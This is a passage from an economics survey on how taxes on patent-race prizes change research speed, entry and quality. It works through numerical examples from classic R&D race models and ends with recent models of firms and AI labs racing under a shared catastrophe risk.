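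Fudenberg and colleagues write that a larger reward raises the follower's expected effort, but their formula implies that it lowers that effort at a given position. A larger reward does lengthen the part of the race in which the firms compete. In the example, tied firms are sure to hurry when four or fewer steps remain without the tax, and when two or fewer remain with the 50 percent tax.

### Effort is highest when rivals are level

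Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, study a race without luck and find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Once a firm is far enough ahead, the other gives up. The lead needed depends on what the prize is worth to each firm and on the firms' interest rates, efficiency and distances from the finish.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, works out an example in which the firms take turns in quick succession. If progress rises with the square root of spending and the firms face the same interest rate, a firm that values the prize at 100 million beats one that values it at 60 million, even if it starts up to 29 percent farther from the finish. A uniform gross tax leaves this advantage unchanged, but a 40 percent tax on the stronger firm alone removes it.

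Harris and Vickers added luck in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Vickers's thesis contains a simple race of this kind, a tug-of-war that a firm wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. A firm that leads by one stage has a two-thirds chance of completing the next stage first, and one that leads by three has an eight-ninths chance. Effort in this model is proportional to the prize at every position, so a gross tax slows every firm by the tax rate and does not change these odds.

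Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, add a halfway point to Lee and Wilde's race, in which firms pay for research until one wins. They find that the leader outspends the follower and that both speed up their research if the follower catches up. The former leader then has more to gain by winning at once, because its position in the race is worth less than before. The former follower is now working for the prize itself instead of for a chance to compete for it.

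The firms in their model also pay a fixed cost for as long as they take part, so a follower may prefer to quit. In their simulations, quitting was most likely when the fixed cost was large, the prize was small or the interest rate was high.

### A two-stage race, solved backward

In this example of Grossman and Shapiro's model, two firms compete for a prize of 100 million. Each must complete two equally difficult stages and knows immediately when the other has completed one. The interest rate is 10 percent. A firm pays 1 million a year to keep its laboratory open and another 100h² million a year for a hazard rate of h in its current stage. The cheapest way to complete a stage is to work at a hazard rate of 0.1, which costs 2 million a year for an average of ten years, or 20 million on average.

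Let W be the part of the prize that the winner keeps after a gross tax. The calculation starts with the last position, in which both firms have completed the first stage. If both work at rate h, a place in the race is worth

L = (hW − 1 − 100h²)/(0.1 + 2h)

As in Lee and Wilde's race, each firm speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals its gain from winning:

200h = W − L

Without a tax, W is 100. The two equations then give a hazard rate of 0.367 and a value of 26.7 million for L.

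In the position before that, one firm is ahead and the other is behind. Let A and B be the values of these two places. If the leader completes its stage, it wins the prize, but if the follower completes its stage, it only draws level. Their choices therefore satisfy

200h_A = W − A and 200h_B = L − B

and the two places are worth

A = (h_A·W + h_B·L − 1 − 100h_A²)/(0.1 + h_A + h_B)

B = (h_B·L − 1 − 100h_B²)/(0.1 + h_A + h_B)

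A level position with the leader is worth 26.7 million to the follower. This is more than the 20 million a stage costs at the cheapest pace, so the follower stays in the race, but at less than half the leader's hazard rate. It draws level 31 percent of the time and wins the race 16 percent of the time.

At the start, each firm compares the value A of taking the lead with the value S of its current position, so 200h = A − S. The table shows the full solution, with hazard rates per year and profits in millions.

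| | No tax | Just under 20% | Just over 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm at the start | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.156 | 0.111 |
| Leader | 0.277 | 0.236 | 0.216 | 0.183 |
| Follower | 0.126 | 0.100 | quits | quits |
| Each firm, level in the last stage | 0.367 | 0.300 | not reached | not reached |
| Average wait for the discovery | 5.7 years | 7.0 years | 7.8 years | 10.0 years |
| Expected profit per firm | 8.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

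At a tax rate of 20 percent, the value of catching up falls to exactly 20 million. At any higher rate, a firm quits as soon as it falls behind. The leader then slows down because it no longer risks being caught.

The firms work harder at the start, however, because whoever completes the first stage will have the second to itself. Each firm's expected profit also rises, despite the slightly higher tax, because the firms avoid an expensive contest in the last stage. Judd, Schmedders and Yeltekin (2002) write in *Optimal Rules for Patent Races* that a smaller prize reduces all research effort. That is true of most of this table, but here effort at the start of the race rises.

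A patent on the halfway result would also remove the follower, but by law rather than because of cost. Grossman and Shapiro find that such patents can intensify competition at the start and still leave the firms better off overall. Taxing the prize at more than about 45 percent ends the race altogether, because even an unopposed leader's position is then worth less than the 20 million it costs to reach.

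The leader might also sell its first-stage result to the follower. With a 40 percent tax, two firms that are level are worth 26.7 million together, while an unopposed leader is worth 23.4 million, so both could gain from a license if there were no net tax on the fee. With the license, the last stage would take 2.1 years on average instead of 5.5. A tax that seems to drive followers out may therefore lead to more licensing instead, if the firms can agree on a price and competition authorities allow it.

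All of this applies to a gross tax. A refundable profit tax would leave every hazard rate in the first column unchanged, including the follower's.

### Profits earned before the finish

Many research projects bring in money before they are finished. Suppose the first firm to complete stage one earns 20 million, perhaps by selling an early version of the product. This makes the firms work harder at the start but does not affect the later positions, since the money has already been earned by then.

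Ignoring interest, a government could raise 40 million by taxing either the final prize alone at 40 percent or both rewards at one third. The follower quits under either tax.

| Tax | Hazard rate per firm, first stage | Leader's hazard rate, last stage | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.245 | 0.277 | 4.9 years |
| 40% on the final prize only | 0.178 | 0.183 | 8.3 years |
| One third on both rewards | 0.170 | 0.194 | 8.1 years |

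Taxing only the final prize makes the halfway reward relatively more valuable, so the firms hurry more toward the milestone and less toward the finish. It is also more likely to make a follower quit, because the follower has already missed the halfway reward and cares only about the final one. A 19 percent tax on both rewards raises 22.8 million and keeps the follower in the race. Raising the same amount from the final prize alone requires a rate of 22.8 percent, which drives the follower out.

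A follower has a further reason to continue if it can also earn something at the halfway point. With a 40 percent tax on the final prize alone, drawing level with the leader is worth 13.3 million, so an untaxed reward of 7 million for finishing the first stage second would be enough to keep the follower in the race.

The difference between the two taxes is larger when the final discovery replaces the early product. Suppose that, instead of the single payment, an unopposed leader earns 3 million a year from the early product and loses this income when it completes the second stage.

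With a 40 percent tax on the final prize alone, the leader takes 8.1 years on average to complete the last stage. Taxing income from the early product at the same rate shortens this to 6.7 years, because waiting becomes less profitable. It also makes the early product worth less, so the firms work less hard in the first stage, but the average wait for the final discovery still falls from 11.4 years to 10.4.

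### When there is no finish

In some industries, each discovery puts a firm ahead only until its rival catches up. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models such an industry with two firms that sell competing products and do research to lower their costs. The follower has to catch up with the leader before it can take the lead.

The firms earn profits throughout the race, so their incentive to innovate depends on how much a discovery would add to those profits. A firm that is level with its rival would gain the difference between its current profit and a leader's. A follower would gain the difference between its current profit and a level firm's, plus the chance of taking the lead later.

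In the simplest case, a leader can be only one step ahead and does no research until its rival catches up. Let π₁, π₀ and π₋₁ be the yearly profits of a firm that is ahead, level or behind. If a hazard rate of x costs βx²/2 a year and there is no imitation, a level firm's hazard rate x₀ and a follower's hazard rate x₋₁ satisfy

x₀²/2 + r·x₀ = (π₁ − π₀)/β

x₋₁²/2 + (r + x₀)·x₋₁ = (π₀ − π₋₁)/β + x₀²/2

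The profit of a level firm appears in both equations with opposite signs, so raising it makes catching up more attractive to a follower but reduces a level firm's gain from pulling ahead.

Suppose a firm earns 10 million a year when ahead, 4 million when level and nothing when behind. The interest rate is 10 percent and β is 80. The table compares three taxes on these profits, with no deduction for research. The last column shows the average time from one tie to the next, during which the industry's best technology advances by one step.

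| Tax | Profit kept when ahead | Profit kept when level | Hazard rate, level firm | Hazard rate, follower | Years per advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 0.300 | 0.192 | 6.9 |
| 50% of all profits | 5 | 2 | 0.192 | 0.123 | 10.8 |
| 50% of profits above 4 million | 7 | 4 | 0.192 | 0.179 | 8.2 |
| 50%, with leaders exempt | 10 | 2 | 0.358 | 0.165 | 7.5 |

The tax on all profits and the tax on profits above 4 million both leave a firm that is level with its rival 3 million a year to gain by pulling ahead, so it does the same amount of research under either. The first tax halves the follower's gain from drawing level, while the second leaves that gain at 4 million, so the follower slows down only a little under the second. The second tax also raises less money, since it collects nothing while the firms are level.

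Exempting leaders from the tax makes level firms work harder than they would without any tax, because they keep only 2 million a year unless they pull ahead. Technology still advances more slowly than it would without the tax. Followers have less reason to catch up, so the industry spends more of its time with a leader that has stopped doing research.

In practice, leaders seldom stop research completely. Aghion and colleagues find that when each step is small, a leader does about as much research as a firm level with its rival, and a follower does more the further behind it is. A tax on leaders' profits would then slow leaders' research and make level firms less eager to pull ahead.

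## When races spend too much on speed

A tax that slows a race benefits the public only if the firms were spending too much on speed. Economists test for this by comparing each firm's spending with what a planner who counts everyone's gains would choose for it. Let W stand for the discovery's value to society when it arrives, while V remains the winner's prize before tax.

In Loury's race, the discovery has an expected present value to society of W·nh/(r+nh), and the research costs nx. The planner raises each firm's spending until the last dollar adds only a dollar of value:

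W · h′(x) · r/(r + nh)² = 1

The firms' own condition was

(1−t)V · h′(x) · (r + (n−1)h)/(r + nh)² = 1

The two conditions give the same spending if the tax rate t* satisfies

1 − t* = (W/V) · r/(r + (n−1)h)

where h is the hazard rate that the planner would choose.

Suppose the interest rate is 5 percent and the planner wants three firms, each working at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. The last fraction is then 0.05/0.45, or one ninth. If the discovery is worth twice as much to society as to the winner, the winner should keep two ninths of the prize, so the tax is 78 percent. If it is worth nine times as much, the right tax is zero, and if it is worth more than that, the firms need a subsidy.

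The fraction measures the value to society of one firm's success today. If that firm doesn't make the discovery, one of its two rivals will, after two and a half years on average. At 5 percent interest, society loses a ninth of W by waiting. The winner therefore adds only a ninth of W but collects the whole prize.

### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

The formula combines two opposing effects on firms' spending. Business stealing leads them to spend too much, but they also ignore the value that goes to customers, imitators and later inventors, which leads them to spend too little.

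For example, let h(x) = 0.13√x, with x in millions, and W = 200 million. The planner would then have each of the three firms spend 2.4 million and accept an average wait of 1.7 years. The table shows what the firms do instead, depending on how much of the 200 million goes to the winner.

| Winner's prize before tax | Research per firm, no tax | Average wait, no tax | Corrective tax on the prize |
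|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 21.9 million | 0.5 years | 89% |
| 100 million | 10.9 million | 0.8 years | 78% |
| 50 million | 5.4 million | 1.1 years | 56% |
| 22.2 million | 2.4 million | 1.7 years | none |
| 10 million | 1.0 million | 2.5 years | subsidy of 12.2 million |

With a prize of 100 million, the firms together spend 25.6 million more than the planner would. The extra spending brings the discovery forward by about eleven months, which is worth only 7.9 million to society, so the race wastes 17.7 million.

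Loury made the comparison for the case in the first row, where the winner captures the full value of the discovery. He found that, for any given number of firms, each firm spends too much, and that too many firms enter. Business stealing is the only error in that case, so his result does not show that actual races are too fast.

To use the formula, a government would have to know how much of the value the winner captures. If it imposed the 78 percent tax when the prize was really 22.2 million and no tax was needed, the average wait would rise from 1.7 years to 3.6, and society would lose 9.7 million. That loss is smaller than the loss from leaving the 100 million prize untaxed.

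The required rate also depends on what firms can deduct. With a prize of 100 million, it would take an 86 percent tax on the winner's profit to match the effect of the 78 percent tax on the gross prize. A refundable profit tax cannot correct the overspending at any rate below 100 percent, because it does not change what firms spend.

Whether a race is too fast also depends on the interest rate. Many of the earlier examples kept the rate close to zero for simplicity. At such a rate, making a discovery sooner has almost no value to society, and the corrective tax approaches 100 percent. Those examples can show how much a tax slows a race, but not whether the race was too fast.

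If firms pay for research by the year, as in Lee and Wilde's race, a discovery today has the further benefit of sparing the rivals their remaining research costs. The winner should therefore keep

(1−t*)V = [rW + (n−1)x]/(r + (n−1)h)

where x is now yearly spending. In Doraszelski's two-firm race for 100 million, each firm spends 6 million a year and the average wait is three years. If W equals V, the planner would prefer 1.6 million a year and a wait of 5.9 years, which takes a tax of 51 percent. If W is twice V, roughly the ratio that some estimates give for social and private returns to research, the tax falls to 24 percent. It reaches zero when W is about 3.1 times V. A leader in this race has only one rival to take the prize from, and a slow one, so it takes much less uncaptured value to cancel out the business stealing.

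### Research as a common pool

The same problem arises when each team works at a fixed pace and decides only whether to join. As in Kitch's comparison with fisheries, each boat counts its own catch but not the fish it takes from the others. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), a team that joins the search expects an equal share of the winnings, which is the average value per team. If each new team raises the chance of success by less than the last, this average is higher than the value the newcomer adds, so too many teams join.

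Suppose the discovery is worth 100 million both to the winner and to society, a team costs 4 million, and each team has a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, equal to the interest rate. With m teams, the present value of each team's expected winnings is 100/(1+m) million. Teams join until this falls to 4 million, so 24 of them enter. The discovery then takes ten months on average, and the teams' total cost of 96 million equals its expected present value.

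Four teams would take five years. Their discovery is worth 80 million in present value instead of 96 million, but they cost only 16 million instead of 96 million. A planner would choose four, because a fifth would cost 4 million and add only 3.3 million of value.

A gross prize tax of 80 percent brings the number of teams down to four. They expect no profit, and the treasury collects 64 million, which is the entire gain from ending the overcrowding. The rule for setting this tax is the earlier formula with the hazard rate of all the teams, mh, in place of the rivals' hazard rate:

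1 − t* = (W/V) · r/(r + mh)

A government could instead hire four teams. Wright compared patents, prizes and procurement in 1983. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani's summary of his analysis, the advantage of patents is that they leave the investment decision to innovators, who know most about the research. The drawback is that patents create a monopoly on the result. A tax on the prize also leaves the decision to innovators, but the government must still estimate how many teams will compete.

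### Why one tax cannot correct both effort and entry

When firms choose both whether to enter and how much to spend, the government has two errors to correct. A planner who chose the number of firms as well as their spending would apply a second condition, that the last firm adds as much value as it costs:

W · h · r/(r + nh)² = x

Dividing this by the first condition gives x = h/h′(x), so the planner wants every firm at its efficient scale. In Loury's race, free entry leaves every firm below that scale, whatever the rate of the gross tax. The tax can change the number of firms, but it can't produce both the number and the size that the planner wants.

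The loss from overspending on speed can be small. Suppose a laboratory costs 4 million, spending a further y million on research gives a hazard rate of 0.05√y, the interest rate is 5 percent, and W and V are both 100 million. The planner would have two firms spend 4 million each on research. The last column of the table shows the discovery's present value minus all costs.

| Policy | Firms | Research per firm | Average wait | Net benefit to society |
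|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 12 | 3.7 million | 0.9 years | 3.7 million |
| 67% tax | 4 | 2.8 million | 3.0 years | 59.7 million |
| 77% tax | 2 | 2.7 million | 6.1 years | 63.3 million |
| 67% tax and 3 million entry fee | 2 | 4.0 million | 5.0 years | 64.0 million |

A tax of 67 percent would lead two firms to spend the right amount, but it leaves enough profit to attract two more. Raising the tax to 77 percent keeps the others out and makes the two that remain spend too little. An entry fee of 3 million solves the problem, because a third firm would expect to earn only 2 million before paying it.

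The fee adds just 0.7 million to what the higher tax achieves alone. Nearly all the waste came from the ten surplus firms, and either policy removes them. A government that could easily observe entry might still prefer the fee, because setting the fee wrong would not also change how hard the firms worked.

### If the winner compensates the losers

Besides a tax, a rule that the winner must compensate the losers can make a firm take account of its rivals' losses. Mortensen (1982) analyzed such a rule in *Property Rights and Efficiency in Mating, Racing, and Related Games*. Rasmusen cites the same work for the more general principle that efficiency usually requires a tax or subsidy on actions that change other people's opportunities.

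Suppose that firms pay by the year, W equals V, and a place in the race is worth L. The winner compensates each of the other firms by paying it L, so a rival's success leaves a firm as well off as before. The winner keeps V − (n−1)L but loses its own place, worth L, so its net gain from winning is V − nL. The whole race is worth nL to the firms together, so each firm now compares the prize with the same sum that a planner would.

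Here are the results for Doraszelski's two-firm race, in millions.

| | Winner keeps | Loser gets | Value of a place in the race | Gain from winning today | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 100 | 0 | 27.8 | 72.2 | 3.0 years |
| 51% tax, revenue goes elsewhere | 48.6 | 0 | 11.7 | 37.0 | 5.9 years |
| Winner compensates loser | 68.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 37.0 | 5.9 years |

Both policies cut the gain from winning today to 37 million, so the firms work at the same pace under either. But compensation leaves each firm better off than in the untaxed race, because the firms keep everything they save by slowing down. The tax leaves each firm much worse off and gives the treasury 39.7 million in present value.

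These are two of many solutions. Doraszelski shows that a planner can choose among pairs of rewards that all lead to the best level of effort. In this example, every extra million for the loser requires another 630,000 for the winner. If the winner kept the full 100 million, the loser would have to receive 81.5 million, paid by someone other than the firms.

Compensation has a serious drawback when entry is open. If a place in the race is worth 31.5 million, firms will join even with little hope of winning. A tax makes places less valuable and keeps some firms out. Hopenhayn and Squintani note that Mortensen's efficiency result applies to a single race in which somebody has assigned the rights to the opportunity, which settles who may take part. A court would also have to estimate what each loser's place was worth. A tax authority needs the same kind of information to set the corrective rate,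 but needn't apply it firm by firm.

### When losers can earn money by copying

Losing firms can often copy the discovery, which in effect compensates them even when no rule requires it. Doraszelski finds that this can reverse the usual conclusion that firms spend too much. They spend too little if a place in the race is worth less than what a loser earns, and too much if it is worth more.

In the first case, a rival's discovery leaves a firm worse off, so each firm hurries to prevent it. In the second, each firm benefits if its rival succeeds. Doraszelski describes this as a change from a preemption game to a waiting game. The table gives the average waits when the winner earns 100 million and society's benefit equals the two firms' combined earnings.

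| Loser earns | Wait in the untaxed race | Wait a planner would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 40 million | 4.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 52 million | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 100 million | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |

When a loser can earn 40 million, the race still ends about eight months too early, down from almost three years. When a loser can earn more than 52 million, the race is already too slow, and any gross tax on the winner slows it further. Counting customers' gains would lower that threshold, since they give the planner another reason to want the race to end sooner.

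But Doraszelski also mentions that companies build fences of patents around a core invention and collect large portfolios that can keep competitors out. Such patents may be worth more to their owners than to society, in which case firms could spend too much even when losers earn something.

Weaker patents might be an alternative to a tax if copying can reduce excessive spending on speed. In *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, Denicolò and Franzoni (2010) examine a proposal to let later inventors share the market if they made the discovery independently. They argue that sharing may turn the race into a waiting game and encourage firms to spend money duplicating an existing invention. In their model, winner-take-all is better in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

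The cost of duplication is an argument for the tax, because a tax on the winner or a cash payment to losers can reduce the gap between winning and losing without requiring anyone to invent the same thing twice.

### How large the prize should be

Judd and colleagues ask when a planner would want to hold a race, whereas all of the comparisons above treat a race as something a government has to correct. Their planner sets the prize as a share of the discovery's benefit to society and chooses how many stages a firm must complete before it gets the patent. The winner then finishes the remaining stages alone.

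Two firms compete, and each can see the other's progress. Each researcher hired for a period independently succeeds or fails, and a firm that hires three moves ahead one stage unless all three fail. The planner knows the two cost levels but not which firm has which.

If the firms are equally efficient and paying the winner imposes no further cost on society, the best policy is for the planner to give the project to one firm at random, instead of holding a race, and let it keep the entire benefit. That firm bears all the costs and receives all the gains, so it has an incentive to work at the right pace.

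But a prize usually has a hidden cost, because a patent holder's high price turns away some customers and a cash prize requires taxes that discourage other activity. Suppose this cost is 25 cents for each dollar of prize. In a five-stage project with equal firms and periods of about a month, the best prize drops to 10 percent of the benefit, and the firms race through all five stages. Competition makes them work faster, which partly makes up for the smaller prize.

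A race can also select the more efficient firm. If one firm's costs are twice the other's, the best prize in the same example is 16 percent of the benefit, and the patent comes after the fourth stage. A short race would make it too easy for the less efficient firm to win by luck. Across the cases with monthly periods and a hidden cost of at least 10 cents, the best prize is between 8 and 34 percent of the benefit.

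A planner who cares only about consumers, and so ignores the firms' spending, always holds a race and offers an even smaller prize. The best prizes in those cases range from 2 to 20 percent.

These numbers can't be read directly as tax rates, because a shorter patent and a tax reduce the prize in different ways. If a patent would earn half of the social benefit, an 80 percent tax would leave the winner with 10 percent of that benefit. A shorter patent could leave the winner with the same share, but it would also end the high price sooner. A tax on the patent holder's profits generally leaves the price unchanged, so it reduces the hidden cost only if the government uses the revenue to cut other harmful taxes.

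The results also suggest that a heavy tax, by making the prize too small, would do much more damage in slow projects than in fast ones. With equal firms and no hidden cost, limiting the winner to at most a tenth of the benefit lowers the net gain from 87.7 to 83.5 percent of the benefit when a period is about a month, and from 60.9 to 46.2 percent when a period is about a year. These losses occur even if the planner adjusts the length of the race.

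### Too many researchers on the same problem

A tax that reduces spending in one race might just move the researchers into another. Hopenhayn and Squintani study this by fixing the total number of researchers and letting them choose among problems. Total research can't be excessive in their model, but too many researchers choose the problems with the highest expected returns, even if the winner of every race captures the full social value of the discovery.

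Suppose two researchers can each work on a problem worth 100 million or one worth 40 million. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 37.5 percent chance of solving it, and if both work on the same problem, the chance that one of them solves it is 50 percent. The expected total value is 52.5 million if they split up and 50 million if both take the larger problem. But each prefers the larger problem even when the other is working on it, because half of a 50 percent chance at 100 million is worth 25 million, while a 37.5 percent chance at 40 million is worth only 15 million.

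Taxing both prizes at the same rate would not change which problem each researcher chooses, because it shrinks the 25 million and the 15 million in the same proportion. A tax of more than 40 percent on the larger prize alone would lead one researcher to choose the smaller problem.

With many problems and researchers, the right tax is progressive, because the market puts too many researchers on the most valuable problems. Suppose m researchers work on a problem worth z, each adds λ to its hazard rate, and the discount rate is r. The market equalizes the value per researcher, λz/(r+λm), across active problems, so r+λm rises in proportion to z. A planner would equalize the value of one more researcher, λrz/(r+λm)², so r+λm would rise only in proportion to the square root of z.

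The two allocations match if the winner keeps an amount proportional to the square root of the prize. For example, a government that left a prize of 25 million untaxed would take 50 percent of a prize of 100 million and 75 percent of one of 400 million. Hopenhayn and Squintani do not propose this schedule, but they suggest subsidizing less profitable lines of research and note that taxes on patent profits could pay for part of the subsidies.

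The loss in this version of the model is moderate. For one common distribution of problem values, the best allocation is worth at most about 20 percent more than the market's. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses can be far larger once researchers move from problem to problem. When one team wins, the others have to pay the cost of switching to another problem, and more researchers have to switch when the problem was more crowded.

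The market also uses up good problems too soon. A valuable problem left unsolved this year will still be there next year, so a planner is in less of a hurry to put everyone on it. An individual researcher has no reason to wait, since somebody else would probably solve it first.

Hopenhayn and Squintani cite work by Lee showing that crowding is not inevitable, since a valuable problem can attract too few researchers if it is also harder than the alternative. They also cite a model by Bryan and Lemus in which researchers switch between problems at no cost and don't duplicate each other's work. In that model, the best approach is for everyone to work on the most valuable problem and then move on to the next.

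The case for taxing the largest prizes most heavily also assumes that winners capture the same share of the social value in every line of research. If the most contested line is the one that benefits outsiders most, the square-root rule could drive researchers away from it even though it still has too few.

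## When speed is paid for in quality or safety instead of money

A gross prize tax can slow a race that is too fast if firms buy speed with money, because it shrinks what the winner gets without changing the price of speed. A firm can also gain speed by publishing before the work is ready or by skipping safety tests, which raises the chance that it never earns the profits. A tax that takes the same share of all those profits reduces the gain from hurrying and the expected loss from hurrying by the same proportion, so the firm hurries as much as before.

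Suppose a firm can raise its chance of winning 100 million from 50 to 60 percent by skipping tests, but this also raises the risk, from 5 to 15 percent, that the product fails and earns nothing. The firm expects 47.5 million if it tests and 51 million if it doesn't. A 50 percent tax halves these amounts to 23.75 million and 25.5 million, so the firm skips the tests with or without the tax.

A refundable profit tax also leaves effort unchanged, because the government pays part of the cost. Here the government bears part of the cost without a refund, because a firm that loses its profits no longer pays tax on them.

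This neutrality appears in several recent models of dangerous or hasty research. The models were mostly built to study other questions, so the tax results below are additions to their formulas.

### Publishing before the work is ready

In *Researcher's Dilemma*, Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017) study researchers who have breakthroughs in private and decide how long to let an idea mature before disclosing it. Waiting improves the work, but whoever discloses first establishes priority. With two identical researchers, the race has a single equilibrium. Making researchers better at discovering ideas affects quality differently from making them better at developing ideas.

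A simple case shows what a tax would do. Suppose an idea that has matured for m years is worth L(m) = 100(1 − e^(−m)) million to whoever discloses it first, and nothing to anyone else. The interest rate r is 5 percent, and a rival discloses the same idea at a hazard rate h of 0.45 a year. The researcher waits while the idea's value grows faster than r + h, and discloses it when

L′(m)/L(m) = r + h

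With a rival, the researcher discloses the idea after 1.1 years, when it is worth 67 million. Without one, the researcher would wait three years and disclose an idea worth 95 million. A 50 percent tax on the prize halves both L(m), the idea's value to the researcher after m years, and L′(m), the rate at which that value grows, so the disclosure date stays the same. The rival faces the same calculation and doesn't change its plans either.

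If waiting also costs money, the tax makes the researcher rush the work. Suppose development costs 10 million a year and the researcher can't deduct it. Without a tax, the researcher discloses after 11 months, when the idea is worth 60 million. A 50 percent tax shortens the wait to nine months, when the idea is worth 53 million. The rival would hurry too, which would shorten the wait further. A gross tax slows firms down in a patent race because they have less reason to pay for speed, but here it hastens disclosure because the researcher has less reason to pay for quality.

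For academics, much of the prize is credit, which no government taxes. The example fits a patentable idea better.

### Stopping before a disaster

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which speed brings the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate of the disaster depends on how far the leading firm has got, and it drops to zero once both firms have stopped, after which they can keep earning from what they have built.

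Advancing a little further raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage and puts all of them at risk. If its rival has stopped, a firm therefore continues only while

proportional gain in profit per year > hazard rate

A firm that could raise its profits by 30 percent with another year of work would accept a hazard rate of up to 0.3 a year. This is true whether the profits are 1 million or 1 billion. The interest rate doesn't matter either, because it affects the firm's possible gain and possible loss equally.

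The condition also limits how far two firms go when each can see immediately whether the other has stopped. Neither goes past the point where a firm level with its rival would no longer gain by continuing alone, because each knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm earns a share of a market. A firm's technology raises its profit at a rate β for any given share, and its share depends on its lead, with a sensitivity of γ. The hazard rate starts at λ₀ and grows at a rate κ. The firms stop no later than

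(1/κ) · ln[(β + γ/2)/λ₀]

Market size appears in the profit formula but not in this one, so a 50 percent tax on profits has no effect. With β = 0.3, γ = 1, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, and time in years, both firms stop after 3.5 years, when there is a 78 percent chance that the disaster has already happened. A firm whose rival had never entered the race would stop after 1.9 years, when that chance would be 44 percent.

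A tax has an effect only if it changes the percentage by which progress raises after-tax profit. The table shows three taxes in this example.

| Tax on each firm's profits | Latest date at which level firms stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 78% |
| 50% of all profits | 3.5 years | 78% |
| Fixed yearly levy equal to half the starting profit | 3.9 years | 85% |
| Progressive, so that four times the profit leaves twice as much after tax | 1.7 years | 39% |

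The fixed levy makes the race more dangerous because a firm has less to lose but still keeps each extra million of profit. The progressive tax halves the proportional gain from advancing, so the firms stop at half the hazard rate.

Advancing costs nothing in this model except the risk. Suppose instead that a year of research costs c and the firm can't deduct it. At a tax rate t on a profit of π, a firm that is level with its rival stops when its proportional gain falls to

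hazard rate + rc/[(1−t)π]

If research costs as much as the firm's yearly profit and the interest rate is 10 percent, the added term is 0.1 without a tax and 0.2 with a 50 percent tax. The firms stop after 3.1 years without the tax and 2.7 years with it. So a gross tax still affects the race through the part of the cost that is money, but in this example it shortens the race by less than five months.

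Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and the disaster is certain. A proportional tax cannot eliminate this equilibrium, because each firm compares what it would earn by stopping first with what it would earn by continuing to race, and the tax reduces both by the same share.

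### Waiting for safety to catch up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can also pause and resume. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from zero to one, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. The threshold might represent the state of research on controlling AI. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can end both firms' profits.

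A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. The authors divide every payoff by the firm's current profit before they solve the model, so the level of profit cannot matter. In the simplest version, the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. The outcome then depends on how it compares with two cutoffs:

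(1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α

Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium, and two firms level on the threshold cannot stay on it forever. Their profits grow at α−β if both race and at g(α−β) if both keep to the threshold. Racing is worth the risk when the difference between these growth rates exceeds the hazard rate.

Above the upper cutoff, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Even if its rival never slows, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a moment, because the hazard it avoids is larger than the growth it gives up, (1−g)α. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

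With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A proportional tax at any rate below 100 percent does not change them. The progressive tax from the earlier table would halve α and β, lowering the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5. At a hazard rate of 0.9, racing and pacing are both possible without the progressive tax, but racing forever is no longer an equilibrium with it. At a hazard rate of 0.3, the progressive tax makes pacing possible.

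A government could instead tax profits only while the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.3 and the discount rate is 3, the discount rate used in the paper's example with these values of α and β. Racing forever is then worth 0.435 per unit of current profit and pacing is worth 0.4, so a firm on the threshold would rather race. A 20 percent tax on profits earned above the threshold lowers the value of racing to 0.348. Pacing is untaxed and still worth 0.4, so the firm now has a reason to prefer it. But the government would have to know where the threshold was, which is harder than measuring profits.

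### Three AI labs with a shared risk

Neither of these models separates the profits a firm has to compete for from those it would earn anyway. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes this distinction, and a tax on only one of the two kinds of profit can speed up a race or slow it down.

Three AI labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The race, which Gan calls the takeoff period, begins with an AI that can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three would have earned.

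If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, which is its uncontested stake. One of the labs also wins the contested prize, worth Π, and an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds. A lab that arrives after T months and wins with probability p expects

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (pΠ + B)

Here H is the cumulative hazard from all three labs, so e^(−H) is the chance of no catastrophe. Since Π and B appear together in the last bracket, taxing both at the same rate t multiplies the whole expression by 1−t and leaves the best research share unchanged.

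To see what a tax on only one of them does, compare the gain and the loss from arriving a month earlier. The lab's money comes a month sooner, which is worth a proportion r. Its odds of winning also improve. With N identical labs, this raises its expected earnings by a proportion k(N−1)q/N, where k measures how much a month's lead matters and q is the contested prize's share of everything the labs could earn:

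q = Π/(Π + NB)

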